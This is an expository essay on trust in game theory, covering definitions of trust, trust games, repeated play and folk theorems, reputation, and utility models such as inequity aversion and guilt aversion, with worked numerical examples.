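In a single encounter with a stranger, there may be no information to buy. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, argues that a trustor who knows nothing of the trustee's motives should keep the money. Ignorance alone does not justify this, because a trustor who thought both replies equally likely would expect 11.5 from trusting and 10 from keeping the money. But the trustor knows that exploiting pays the trustee 7 more, which is a reason to put p well below a half.

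Faulkner considers two ways of raising it again. David Gauthier held that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, because people shut out those who lack it. Philip Pettit pointed out that nearly everyone wants to be well thought of, so a trustee may honour trust to keep the trustor's good opinion. Faulkner replies that both arguments depend on facts about the trustee that a completely ignorant trustor doesn't have. That is correct, but the trustor may not need to know much. In the game above, it is enough that more than two in seven trustees have Gauthier's disposition, or value a stranger's good opinion at more than 7.

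### Trust as a belief, a choice or a relation

Writers on these games use the word "trust" for different things. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defines it as a belief, "a particular level of subjective probability" that another agent will do something. In his account, we trust people when that probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. Coleman treats placing trust as an action with consequences, such as sending the £200,000.

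The belief and the action can each occur without the other. Someone may be sure that a colleague would repay a loan but never have occasion to lend. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a volume on the social science of trust, describes immigrants who depend on people from their own country despite the risk of exploitation. Some judge the risk worth taking, but others have no choice. Bacharach and colleagues cite a definition that requires both the belief and the action, in which the trustor trusts if it makes the risky choice because it expects the trustee to honour trust.

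On Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. As Hardin puts it in a passage from his 2002 book, reproduced by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". The high probability that you will cooperate must therefore come from your interest in maintaining the relationship.

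In game terms, Hardin's trustee has an extra payoff. Suppose the trustee who could take 22 by exploiting the trustor values their future dealings at 8, and would lose them by exploiting. Honouring trust is then worth 15 + 8 = 23, which is more than 22, so the trustee is no longer tempted to exploit. Once the payoffs include future dealings, this is therefore not a trust game by Bacharach and colleagues' definition. Own-reward maximisers can have this kind of trust, but only if they expect to deal with each other again, because, as Faulkner objects, the extra 8 disappears in a one-off game.

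These definitions explain most of a dispute about whether cooperation requires trust. Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), argue that much cooperation happens without trust. People in a small community keep agreements to protect their reputations, courts enforce contracts between firms, and employers can give great responsibility to workers they monitor. Kuipers, who thinks voluntary cooperation does require trust, argues in *Trust and Cooperation* that Cook and colleagues disagree because they use the word in a much stronger sense, close to "devoted love".

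Kuipers counts it as trust when a driver goes through a green light relying on others to stop at the red, because the driver accepts vulnerability and expects them to behave well. On Hardin's account it is not trust, because the other drivers are strangers with no relationship to continue. But "devoted love" exaggerates what Hardin's account requires. The definition that Woodruff quotes from Cook and colleagues in *Book review* (2008) requires only a belief that the other party has an incentive to act in one's interest. Woodruff objects that incentives may be too weak a basis for trust, which is almost the reverse of Kuipers's complaint.

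The two sides agree that coerced cooperation does not involve trust, but they disagree more seriously about what happens when trust declines. Kuipers fears that a society that loses trust will cooperate less and handle threats badly. Cook and colleagues think distrust can lead people to build better institutions, as when the founders of the United States set up checks and balances because they distrusted government. But *Whom Can We Trust?* also acknowledges that deep and widespread distrust of government can undermine the institutions meant to replace personal trust. Each side can therefore be right, depending on whether institutions such as courts and inspectors still work.

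### Is calculated trust only reliance?

Many philosophers, and at least one prominent economist, doubt that anything in these models is really trust. In Baier's terms, a trustor who has calculated that the trustee's incentives favour cooperation seems only to be relying on those incentives, as a climber relies on a rope.

*Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) recounts Oliver Williamson's 1993 objection to Coleman's example of the Hambros loan. Williamson argued that the loan is completely explained by the manager's knowledge of the shipowner's business and his wish for more of it. Saying that the manager also trusted the shipowner is therefore "redundant at best" and may mislead people into thinking that something warmer was involved. Williamson kept the word "trust" for close personal relationships, where people do not monitor each other and are inclined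 to forgive. In a comment that accompanies *Cooperation Without Trust?*, he remarked that economists already use the term "credible commitments" for what that work calls "encapsulated interest".

The philosopher Martin Hollis (1998) located the problem in the trustee's reasoning. *Mind the Economy/Justice 157*, an Il Sole 24 Ore column on his work, illustrates it with promises. The point of promising is to bind oneself before there are reasons to back out, so a promise that binds only while it is convenient is not a promise. An own-reward maximiser's promise to honour trust has this flaw, because the agent will keep it only if honouring trust would have maximised its reward anyway, which makes the promise useless when the trustor needs it.

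Cohen gives the best reply, which separates what trust is from the reasons for it. He defines trusting someone to do something as relying on their commitment to do it, and one can do that for entirely calculated reasons. A firm that buys without a contract because its supplier has always kept its word is relying on the supplier's commitment. If it does so only because the supplier stands to make a large profit, it is betting on the supplier's incentive, though an observer would see the same transaction in both cases.

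Cohen's distinction implies that a trustor using Coleman's formula can calculate the probability that the trustee does not calculate. The formula works the same way whether p measures how often the trustee keeps its word or how often keeping it happens to pay. Williamson is therefore right that the formula doesn't pick out trust in the fuller sense, but wrong to conclude that calculation excludes such trust. Hollis's objection still holds because it concerns the trustee, and a trustee that maximises its own reward has no reason other than incentives to keep its word.

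The difference matters when the payoffs change. The trustee who valued future dealings at 8 honours trust when exploiting yields 22, but exploits when it yields 30. A trustee committed to keeping its word may honour trust in both cases. A trustor who has watched only the first game cannot tell the two trustees apart, and will be wrong about one of them when the payoff from exploiting rises.

Faulkner reports Bernard Williams's argument that if people value trustworthiness only for what it brings, someone will always be able to profit by abandoning it. Williams concluded that a society needs members who value trustworthiness for its own sake, but he held that no argument starting from a game-theoretic statement of the problem could show that it has such value. Game theory can still represent agents who value it this way. Adding 8 to the trustee's utility for honouring trust as such has the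 same effect in this game as adding 8 for future business, and it also works between strangers. There is no reason in the mathematics to have that utility, though a parent or a designer might provide one.

A trustworthy agent also does not always do what the trustor hopes for. A thirsty traveller asks a householder for water from the well. The householder refuses because the well is poisoned, and walks off to get clean water from a tank behind the house. Faulkner uses this case to argue that trustworthiness is a response to another's need, not to their expectations. In the trust game, need and expectation cannot diverge, because both players know every payoff in advance.

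### Does the trust game confuse trust with cooperation?

Perret and colleagues object that game-theoretic models usually measure trust by counting cooperative moves, such as sending money in the investment game, and so confuse cooperation with one of its causes. If trusting someone just means making the cooperative move, the common claim that trust increases cooperation can't explain why people cooperate.

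This is a good objection to treating the choice alone as trust, but it is much weaker against models that treat trust as a belief, because belief and choice can then vary separately. A trustor who always thinks the trustee has a 30 per cent chance of honouring trust should trust when the payoffs are 10, 15 and 8, where the threshold is 2/7, but should stay out of Kreps's game, where it is 1/3. An experimenter who counted moves would report that trust had vanished, although only the payoffs had changed. If the payoffs in Kreps's game stayed fixed and the trustor's estimate rose from 30 to 40 per cent, the trustor would enter the game, and it would then be informative to say that trust had increased cooperation.

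To use this defence, a researcher has to find out what the trustor believes. Bacharach and colleagues recorded trustors' choices and also asked how confident they were that the trustee would honour their trust. Perret and colleagues object that it may not be possible to inspect the internal states of people or language models. They propose measuring trust by how much an agent reduces its monitoring of a partner, which an observer can record without knowing what the agent thinks. This measure requires a game with several rounds, because a trustor who meets the trustee only once has no later chance to reduce monitoring.

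## Repeated play and reputation

If Hume's farmers will still be neighbours next year and the early farmer stays at home, the other can refuse to help him at every later harvest. Repetition can therefore give agents that maximise their own reward a reason to cooperate without changing what they want, provided they care enough about later rounds.

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. A payoff of 1 is worth δ now if it comes in the next round, δ² in the round after that, and so on. A low δ can mean the players are impatient or that they may never meet again. Perret and colleagues use the second reading. If a game continues with probability w after each round, it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

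### The threat of permanent defection

Suppose the two prisoners face their dilemma again and again. Each stays silent until someone testifies, and testifies in every round after that. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If both follow it, each gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A prisoner who testifies gets T once and P in every later round. Staying silent is at least as good if

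R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 0, −1, −3 and −4, the discount factor must be at least 1/3 to sustain cooperation. Testifying saves a prisoner one year now but adds two years in every later round, so cooperation can hold even when later rounds count for much less than the current one. If the discount factor is the probability of another round, a game at this threshold lasts only one and a half rounds on average.

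The threat to testify is credible because a prisoner who expects the other to testify gains nothing by staying silent. A harsher threat would not lower the threshold, because a prisoner can avoid serving more than three years a round by always testifying.

The same calculation works for the other games. If a player who defects gains g now and loses h in each later round, δ must be at least g/(g + h) for cooperation to last.

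| Who might defect | Gain now | Loss in each later round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Hume's early farmer | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| One of four public goods players | 5 | 10 | 0.33 |
| A trustee who gets 15 by honouring trust and 22 by exploiting it | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |
| One of four herders | 352 | 225 | 0.61 |
| One of 99 herders | 612 | 24 | 0.96 |

Cooperation in large groups requires much more patience. One of 99 herders has only a small share of the cooperative profit to lose, but can still make a large profit by overgrazing while the others limit their grazing.

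The trustee in the table is the one who could take 22 by exploiting the trustor but resisted when future dealings were worth 8. Those dealings bring 5 more per round than being shut out, for a total of 5δ/(1 − δ). This total equals 8 when δ is about 0.62, which is slightly more than the trustee needs. Patience and the prospect of more business can therefore be enough to produce Hardin's "encapsulated interest".

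### The folk theorem

Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) generalised the argument. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome by threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium for ever. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, because the basic version circulated before anyone published it.

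Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) allowed harsher punishments in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Each player has a minimum payoff, the lowest to which the others can hold that player however well that player responds. Any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than this minimum can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. After a deviation, the others hold the deviator to the minimum for a limited number of rounds and punish anyone who fails to take part. The theorem covers every two-player game, and larger games whose payoffs make it possible to reward the punishers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimum is P, so Friedman's simpler threat is already the harshest available.

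The theorem establishes what patient players can sustain, but it doesn't predict what they will do. Two prisoners who both testify in every round are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. Some very unequal arrangements are equilibria too. Suppose one prisoner always stays silent while the other testifies in every second round. The first serves two and a half years a round on average and the second half a year. The first still does better than under permanent defection, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain the arrangement. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) points out that one can read folk theorems as either good or bad news.

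Since nothing in the theorem selects the good equilibrium, the players need some reason to expect it, and here trust becomes useful. Suppose a prisoner chooses between grim trigger and always testifying, and thinks that the partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always testifies. Against a grim-trigger partner, grim trigger costs one year in the first round and saves two in every later round. Against a partner who always testifies, it simply costs one year. It is therefore the better choice if

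p × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

Repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which a player does better by cooperating if the partner is likely enough to cooperate too. The probability required falls as the discount factor δ rises. At δ = 1/3 the player must be certain that the partner will cooperate, while a probability of 1/2 is enough at δ = 0.5 and 1/18 is enough at δ = 0.9. Cooperation in a long relationship therefore requires little trust.

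### A known last round

This reasoning breaks down if both prisoners know which round is the last. In that round, testifying cannot lose them any future cooperation, so both testify. In the round before, both know they will testify in the last round whatever happens, so they testify in that round too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so they testify in every round, whether there are two or a thousand.

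Testifying in every round is nevertheless not a dominant strategy, as the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out. Against a partner who plays grim trigger for ten rounds, a prisoner who always testifies gets 27 years in jail, while one who stays silent for nine rounds and testifies in the tenth gets nine. The unravelling therefore depends on what the prisoners believe about each other. Each must be sure that the other is a self-interested maximiser, that the other is sure of this too, and so on without end. They must be sure of the number of rounds in the same way, and *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from this shared certainty about the number makes cooperation possible.

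Unravelling also requires a one-shot game with only one equilibrium. Suppose the prisoners face their dilemma once and then go on two stag hunts, with payoffs on the same scale and no discounting. They agree to hunt stags if both stayed silent and hares otherwise. A prisoner who testifies gains 1 and then loses 1 on each hunt, so both stay silent. Hunting stags together and hunting hares together are both equilibria, so the threat to hunt hares is credible even on the last hunt.

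### A small chance of a committed partner

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the other player is enough to restore cooperation. One player, Col, thinks there is a small probability q that the other, Row, can play only Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Otherwise Row is an ordinary own-reward maximiser. Both players know the number of rounds.

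In the proof, mutual defection has a payoff of 0 and mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1. For the prisoners, one unit of payoff is then two fewer years in jail, defecting on a cooperator is worth 1.5, and cooperating with a defector is worth −0.5.

If a selfish Row defects when Tit-for-Tat would have cooperated, Col knows that Row is selfish. Both players then defect for the rest of the game, so Row gets at most 1.5 now and nothing afterwards. If both have cooperated so far and n rounds remain, Col can keep cooperating until Row defects. Col then gets n if Row is committed to Tit-for-Tat, and loses at most 0.5 if not. If q is the probability that Row is committed, Col can expect at least qn − 0.5. By imitating Tit-for-Tat, Row gets within 2 units of Col's payoff, which is worth more than a single gain of 1.5 when many rounds remain. Using worst-case bounds at each step, the proof shows that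 a selfish Row will imitate Tit-for-Tat as long as more than 5/q + 2 rounds remain.

If q is 10 per cent, the bound guarantees cooperation until the last 52 rounds, however long the game is. In a game of a thousand rounds, both players cooperate for at least the first 947, leaving aside equilibria where both could do better in another equilibrium. If q is 1 per cent, the bound guarantees cooperation only until the last 503 rounds, so it guarantees nothing in a game of a hundred. However, Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, and Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the model predicted people's behaviour well.

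Row will imitate Tit-for-Tat even if Col knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row isn't sure that Col knows. Row hopes to deceive Col, and Col will gladly pretend to be deceived.

What players suspect about each other matters more than how strongly they suspect it. Col might instead suspect that Row enjoys mutual cooperation enough not to defect on a cooperator. If only Col has this suspicion, both players defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds, but there are others in which they don't. Fudenberg and Maskin showed more generally that a modeller can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows in an infinitely repeated game by choosing which kind of irrational player the others suspect, while keeping the probability of that kind tiny.

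### A trustee with a reputation

In many trust games, only the trustee plays for long. A shop, for example, may serve thousands of customers who each come once. None can punish the shop later, but each can find out how it treated earlier customers.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the central result in 1989, as Li and Pei (2020) describe in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*. Suppose a shop's customers give some positive probability, however small, to its being committed to good service. If the shop is patient enough, it can earn nearly as much on average, in every equilibrium, as it would if customers were certain of its commitment. It only has to serve everyone well, because customers who keep seeing good service eventually stop expecting bad service. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) extends the result, for a natural class of games, to customers who remember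 only the last few rounds. If customers give no probability to the shop being committed, there are still equilibria in which it always serves badly and they always expect it to.

This result rules out bad equilibria when both sides choose simultaneously, because later customers then learn what the shop did whether or not the current one trusted it. In the trust game, the trustee moves only after the trustor has trusted, so a trustee whom nobody trusts never gets to show that it would have honoured trust. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, points out that permanent distrust therefore remains an equilibrium, even if there is a small chance that the trustee is committed.

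A good reputation also doesn't require constant good behaviour. In the game where trustors need a probability of 2/7, they would keep trusting a trustee who could bind itself to honour trust just over two times in seven. The trustee would average almost 20 a round, compared with 15 for always honouring trust, and the trustors would do barely better than by staying out. Pei studies sellers who are all tempted to cheat, but whose exact costs buyers do not know. In the equilibria that are best for a patient seller, the seller alternates between building up its reputation and using it up, and most types of seller cheat about as often in the long run as buyers will tolerate.

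### Strangers

In a large community, a player may not know who their current partner is or how that partner has played before. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that cooperation is possible even then. In each round, players are paired at random for a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they see only what happens in their own matches. Each player cooperates until they meet a defection, then defects in every later round. A first defection therefore sets off others and eventually reaches the player who started it. If players are patient enough, this prospect deters them from defecting first.

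Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that someone who meets the first defection knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and would rather keep cooperating than spread the defection. Kandori's solution to this problem works only if cooperating with a defector causes a very large loss, and in large communities the loss has to be implausibly large. A single mistake also destroys cooperation throughout the community.

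Glenn Ellison fixed much of this in 1994 by adding amnesties. After each round, everyone sees a random signal that sometimes prompts all the players to start cooperating again. Players are more willing to carry out this milder punishment, because a defection they pass on does less lasting damage. With the right frequency of amnesties, patient players can sustain cooperation for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, even if they occasionally make independent mistakes. Permanent defectors are harder to deal with, because players who believe there are many of them have little reason to cooperate after an amnesty.

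Chains of defection don't carry over directly to trust between buyers and sellers. A buyer who has met one cheat still expects most sellers to be honest, so he gains nothing by refusing to buy from the next. Pei describes a more elaborate equilibrium, due to Deb and González-Díaz, that solves this problem for large communities of patient players.

Better information makes cooperation much easier to sustain. Kandori also proved a folk theorem for communities whose members carry a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with their conduct. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, considers players who observe and talk to only their neighbours in a network. In this setting, a folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed, so that no single player can block news of a defection.

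### Errors and the cost of watching

Grim trigger is a poor strategy for players who make mistakes. If each prisoner testifies by accident in one round out of a hundred, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average and ends cooperation for good. Perret and colleagues show that two Tit-for-Tat players also lose mutual cooperation after one error. A player who has come to trust the partner and checks only occasionally will overlook many errors, so cooperation continues.

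Errors of observation can also make punishment hard to coordinate. Players who all see the same noisy signal can at least agree on when to punish, but if each sees a different signal, a player who observes a defection cannot tell whether anyone else did. According to *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), Takuo Sugaya's work in the 2010s provided the first general folk theorem for this second case without communication. But *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* shows that repetition hardly helps in some large games. If the signals are so noisy that one player's action barely changes them, play in every round must be close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

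Noise also erodes reputations. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player whose actions others see only with error. Once the player's reputation is well established, one more bad signal hardly changes anyone's opinion, so a small lapse does the player almost no harm. The player therefore lapses repeatedly, and others eventually learn that it was never committed. The reputation is still valuable early on, but it can last forever only if the behaviour would be an equilibrium of the one-shot game anyway, or if something keeps renewing others' uncertainty about the player, such as a possible change of owner.

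When observation is costly, trust can undermine the threat of punishment that supports it. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, note that players have no reason to check on a partner who is certain to cooperate. But if nobody checks, the partner can defect unseen, and grim trigger fails in the first round. In their solution, players sometimes choose their actions at random, which gives their partners a reason to check occasionally. Because the checks can be rare, a folk theorem holds for any observation cost, provided the players are patient enough and also receive some free but noisy information.

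### How fragile are these results?

In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers calls attempts to explain cooperation by repetition "fragile", because they give different results for finite and infinite games and are tractable only when the same game is repeated. He had earlier written that they also require a lot of knowledge and computation.

Results from the 1980s largely answer the complaint about finite and infinite games. Cooperation depends on whether the players are certain of the last round and of each other's selfishness, and real partners seldom are. A relationship that will certainly end, but at an unknown time, can support cooperation as well as an infinite one can. In the finite game, however, the outcome depends on which kinds of unusual player people suspect they might face, so a modeller can produce a preferred result by choosing what the players suspect.

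Most of the proofs assume that the players repeat one game, but the underlying mechanism does not require it. The prisoners who went on to hunt stags kept their agreement across two different games. The threat of ending cooperation deters defection as long as future cooperation is worth more than the gain from defecting today. At δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18 years to a prisoner. The prisoner will therefore cooperate in any game where defecting gains less than 18 years, but defect if it gains more.

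Kuipers's strongest point is about knowledge. The players have to know roughly what the others want and how patient they are, and find out what the others did. They also have to settle on the same equilibrium from a very large number. Neighbours may manage this through habit and conversation, but strangers who meet once at a junction usually cannot unless labels or institutions provide the information.

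### Is such an agent trustworthy?

A prisoner who stays silent only because of grim trigger is reliable while the conditions hold, but not trustworthy, since the threat works only by making exploitation unprofitable. If the partner stops watching, or the last round arrives, the prisoner testifies. Hardin would be more willing to call this prisoner trustworthy, because the prisoner wants the relationship to continue. But a trustor who relies on this must track the prisoner's incentives, whereas Mayer and colleagues hold that trust does not depend on monitoring.

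A long record of cooperation does not show that an agent is committed to cooperating. In the 1982 model, a selfish Row and a committed Row play identically until near the end, so after 947 rounds of unbroken cooperation, Col still puts the probability that Row is committed at 10 per cent. The selfish Row benefits from this doubt, because if its selfishness were common knowledge, neither player would cooperate, even in the first round.

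## Putting trustworthiness and fairness into the utilities

Besides repeating the game, one can get agents to cooperate by changing their preferences. An agent that dislikes betraying its partner, or ending up with more than its partner, may cooperate even in a single encounter that nobody else will hear about, and can still be an expected-utility maximiser.

### Kuipers's repair

*Trust and Cooperation* treats the bad outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma as a sign that a model counting only years in jail leaves something out. Kuipers argues that if the choice that maximises utility is obviously worse than the available alternatives, the model is probably wrong. Mackenzie quotes him in *A Focus on Trust* as saying, "It is the model that is wrong, not the math."

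Kuipers thinks that the missing factor is trustworthiness. He adds 1 to a prisoner's payoff for cooperating and subtracts 1 for defecting:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 + 1 = 0 | −4 + 1 = −3 |
| **Defect** | 0 − 1 = −1 | −3 − 1 = −4 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the partner does, so it is dominant. Both prisoners stay silent and serve one year each.

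In general, if b is the amount added for cooperating and subtracted for defecting, cooperation is dominant when R + b > T − b and S + b > P − b, that is, when b exceeds both (T − R)/2 and (P − S)/2. Both thresholds are 1/2 for the prisoners, so a bonus of 1 is enough. This bonus raises the utility of cooperating by 2 relative to defecting, so Kuipers's prisoner would serve up to two extra years to avoid betraying a partner.

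If all the sentences are ten times longer, testifying saves ten years instead of one, so b has to exceed 5 for the prisoners to cooperate. With a bonus of 1, a prisoner whose partner stays silent gets −10 + 1 = −9 by cooperating and 0 − 1 = −1 by defecting, and both prisoners defect again. Multiplying the bonus by ten as well would restore cooperation, but only if we assume that each prisoner would give up twenty years for a partner.

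Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, admits that the repair is "not robust to the choice of reward and penalty values". His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If cooperating earns a bonus of 1 and defecting a penalty of 1, both are worth 4 when the partner cooperates, so the player is merely indifferent between them.

The prisoners in the repaired game do not need to trust each other. Both are trustworthy, but since cooperating is dominant, neither has to expect anything of the other. In a trust game, the trustor would still have to judge the trustee. In the earlier example, each player gets 10 without trust and 15 if the trustee honours it, while a trustee who does not honour it gets 22 and leaves the trustor with 8. The bonus makes a trustee honour trust if 2b > 7, but the trustor still needs a probability of at least 2/7 that this trustee's b is large enough.

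Some critics would allow only objective quantities such as money or jail time into the utilities. Kuipers replies that good poker players have to estimate an opponent's character, including how willing the opponent is to bluff. But that estimate affects the player's probabilities, while the utilities still depend on the chips. The analogy supports including the trustor's beliefs about the trustee in the model, which the standard theory already does.

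### The revealed-preference reply

The game theorist Ken Binmore separates modelling a game from analysing it. Modelling includes writing down everything that motivates the players, and analysing means working out what players with those motives will do. If a prisoner hates betraying people, the payoffs should include this from the start, and T may then no longer be greater than R. Adding the motive later changes the game, but the original theorem still holds whenever T > R > P > S.

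Binmore also holds that payoffs are revealed preferences, which only record what a player would choose. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes his reasoning about two players, Adam and Eve. If Adam would defect knowing that Eve was going to cooperate, the modeller makes T larger than R. If he would also defect knowing that Eve was going to defect, the modeller makes P larger than S. If he would defect in both cases, then to be consistent he must also defect when he doesn't know what Eve will do. The philosopher Schwarz remarks that, on this view, a game isn't a true Prisoner's Dilemma unless the players defect. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis "trivial" and wonders why some scholars need so badly to deny it.

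Lehtinen objects that choices in a game cannot define its payoffs. The prisoners never get to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, for example, so nothing they do in the game reveals which they prefer. Payoffs must therefore represent preferences that the players already have. But Lehtinen accepts Binmore's conclusion that if someone cooperates in a supposed Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs did not fully describe that person's motives and constraints.

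Kuipers expected the complaint that his matrix is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers that "this is exactly the point". The two sides therefore do not disagree about any theorem. Kuipers is right that equating utility with years in jail is an assumption about what the prisoners want, and that careless modellers make it without noticing. This matters most for machines, because their designers choose the utilities. But Binmore is also right that changing the payoffs cannot show that defecting was a mistake under the original ones.

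Kuipers's test for a bad model is unreliable, though. In the 2023 article he writes that the model must be incorrect when maximising utility "yields a solution that fails to maximize utility". But each prisoner who defects does maximise his own utility, given what the other does, and only their combined utility falls short. A model can also be correct in predicting a bad outcome. Gordon's model of open fisheries predicts that fishermen will compete away all their profit, and real fleets did grow far too large. Showing that a model has the wrong utilities requires evidence about what the agents want or do.

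Changing the utilities can also make a theory too flexible. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, points out that a theorist with enough parameters can fit a utility function to any behaviour. The fit is informative only if the same function then predicts behaviour in new situations. This is a reason to prefer a formula that covers many games over a bonus chosen for one.

### Altruism and inequity aversion

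The simplest such formula adds the other player's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, to the player's own. The more generous of Hume's early farmers used a weight of a half. If the partner stays silent, a prisoner gets −1 − w by staying silent and −4w by testifying. If the partner testifies, the prisoner gets −4 by staying silent and −3 − 3w by testifying. Silence is better in both cases if w is above 1/3.

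Altruism of this kind is much less effective at making the trustee honour trust in the trust game. Both players get 15 if the trustee honours trust, while the trustor gets 8 and the trustee 22 if it does not. Honouring trust therefore moves 7 from the trustee to the trustor and adds nothing to the total, so the trustee does it only if w is above 1, which means caring more about the trustor than about itself. Returning money in the investment game is also a pure transfer, so an altruist with a weight of a half would keep everything.

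Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, suggested that some people dislike inequality itself. If a player receives x and the other receives y, the player's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much the player minds being behind and β how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1, and that β ≤ α because people usually mind being behind more. A player with β = 1/2 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player.

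The trustee now gets 15 from honouring trust and 22 − 14β from exploiting it, so it is trustworthy if β is above 1/2. If a prisoner's partner stays silent, the prisoner gets −1 from silence and −4β from testifying, so it stays silent if β is above 1/4. If the partner testifies, silence gives −4 − 4α, which is always worse than the −3 from testifying. Two sufficiently inequity-averse prisoners are therefore playing a Stag Hunt. If α and β are both 1/2, a prisoner should stay silent only when the probability that its partner will do so is above 3/4, the same threshold as for the hunters.

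Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves all these conditions unchanged, because the inequality grows along with the temptation. In this respect the formula is clearly better than a fixed bonus.

But inequity aversion also makes trustors more cautious. A trustor with α = 1/2 who ends up with 8 while the trustee has 22 gets a utility of 8 − 7 = 1. Trusting then risks 9 to gain 5, so the trustor needs the probability of reciprocation to be at least 9/14, or about 64 per cent, compared with 29 per cent without inequity aversion.

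A single selfish member can prevent cooperation in a group whose other members care a great deal about fairness. Suppose that three of the four public goods players give all 10 tokens and end up with 15 each, while a free rider gives nothing and ends up with 25. A contributor who holds back one token gains half a token and closes the gap with the free rider by one, but gets one token ahead of each of the two other contributors. Fehr and Schmidt average the effects of inequality over the other players, so this contributor gains 1/2 + α/3 and loses 2β/3. Because α is at least β, the loss could exceed the gain only if β were above 3/2, which the model rules out. In the only equilibrium, nobody gives anything.

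Punishment can reverse this result. Suppose that, after seeing the contributions, players can destroy one another's tokens by paying less than 4/15 of a token for each one destroyed. Then one contributor with α = 4 and a β of at least 1/2 can keep three entirely selfish players contributing. The threat of punishment is credible because this contributor hates being behind enough to pay to punish a free rider. Everyone giving nothing is still an equilibrium.

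### Guilt, trust responsiveness and norms

Inequity aversion depends only on what the players end up with. A trustee may also care about what the trustor expected. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg formalised this in 2007 as guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expected.

Suppose the trustee believes that the trustor expected it to honour trust with probability q. The trustor's expected payoff was then 15q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 7q. Exploitation gives the trustor only 8, which falls short of that expectation by 7q. If guilt lowers the trustee's utility by g for each unit of this shortfall, exploiting gives the trustee 22 − 7gq. Honouring trust gives it 15, so it honours trust if gq > 1. With g = 2, it does so when it thinks the trustor's confidence was above 50 per cent.

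Trusting someone can therefore give them a reason to be trustworthy. A trustor who cares only about money trusts only if q is at least 2/7. A trustee who understands this and has a g above 3.5 can infer from being trusted that gq is greater than 1, and so honours trust.

Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo use the broader term "trust responsiveness" for a tendency to honour trust because one believes one is trusted. Guilt could cause this, and so could the wish for a good opinion that Pettit described. If living up to the trustor's confidence is worth vq to the trustee, it honours trust when vq > 7. With v = 10, it would do so at a q of 0.8 but not at 0.5. In this game a trustee with v = 7g behaves like a guilt-averse one. The two trustees would differ if exploitation barely hurt the trustor, because the first would still want to live up to the trustor's opinion while the second would have little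 to feel guilty about. Both motives can make distrust self-fulfilling, because a trustee that thinks nobody expects much of it has less reason to behave well.

Payoffs that depend on beliefs require psychological game theory, an extension of standard game theory. Matthew Rabin used it in 1993 to model people who want to be kind to those who mean well and to hurt those who mean harm. His model covers only two players who choose simultaneously. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but left them out of their own formula because psychological game theory is much harder to apply.

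The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri starts from social norms instead in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her formula, a player's utility is their own payoff minus k times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to someone else, where k is the player's sensitivity to that norm. Suppose the prisoners' norm is to stay silent if one's partner does. Testifying against a silent partner causes the partner a loss of three years, so its utility is 0 − 3k, compared with −1 for silence. A prisoner with k above 1/3 therefore stays silent. If the partner testifies, the norm requires nothing and the prisoner testifies too.

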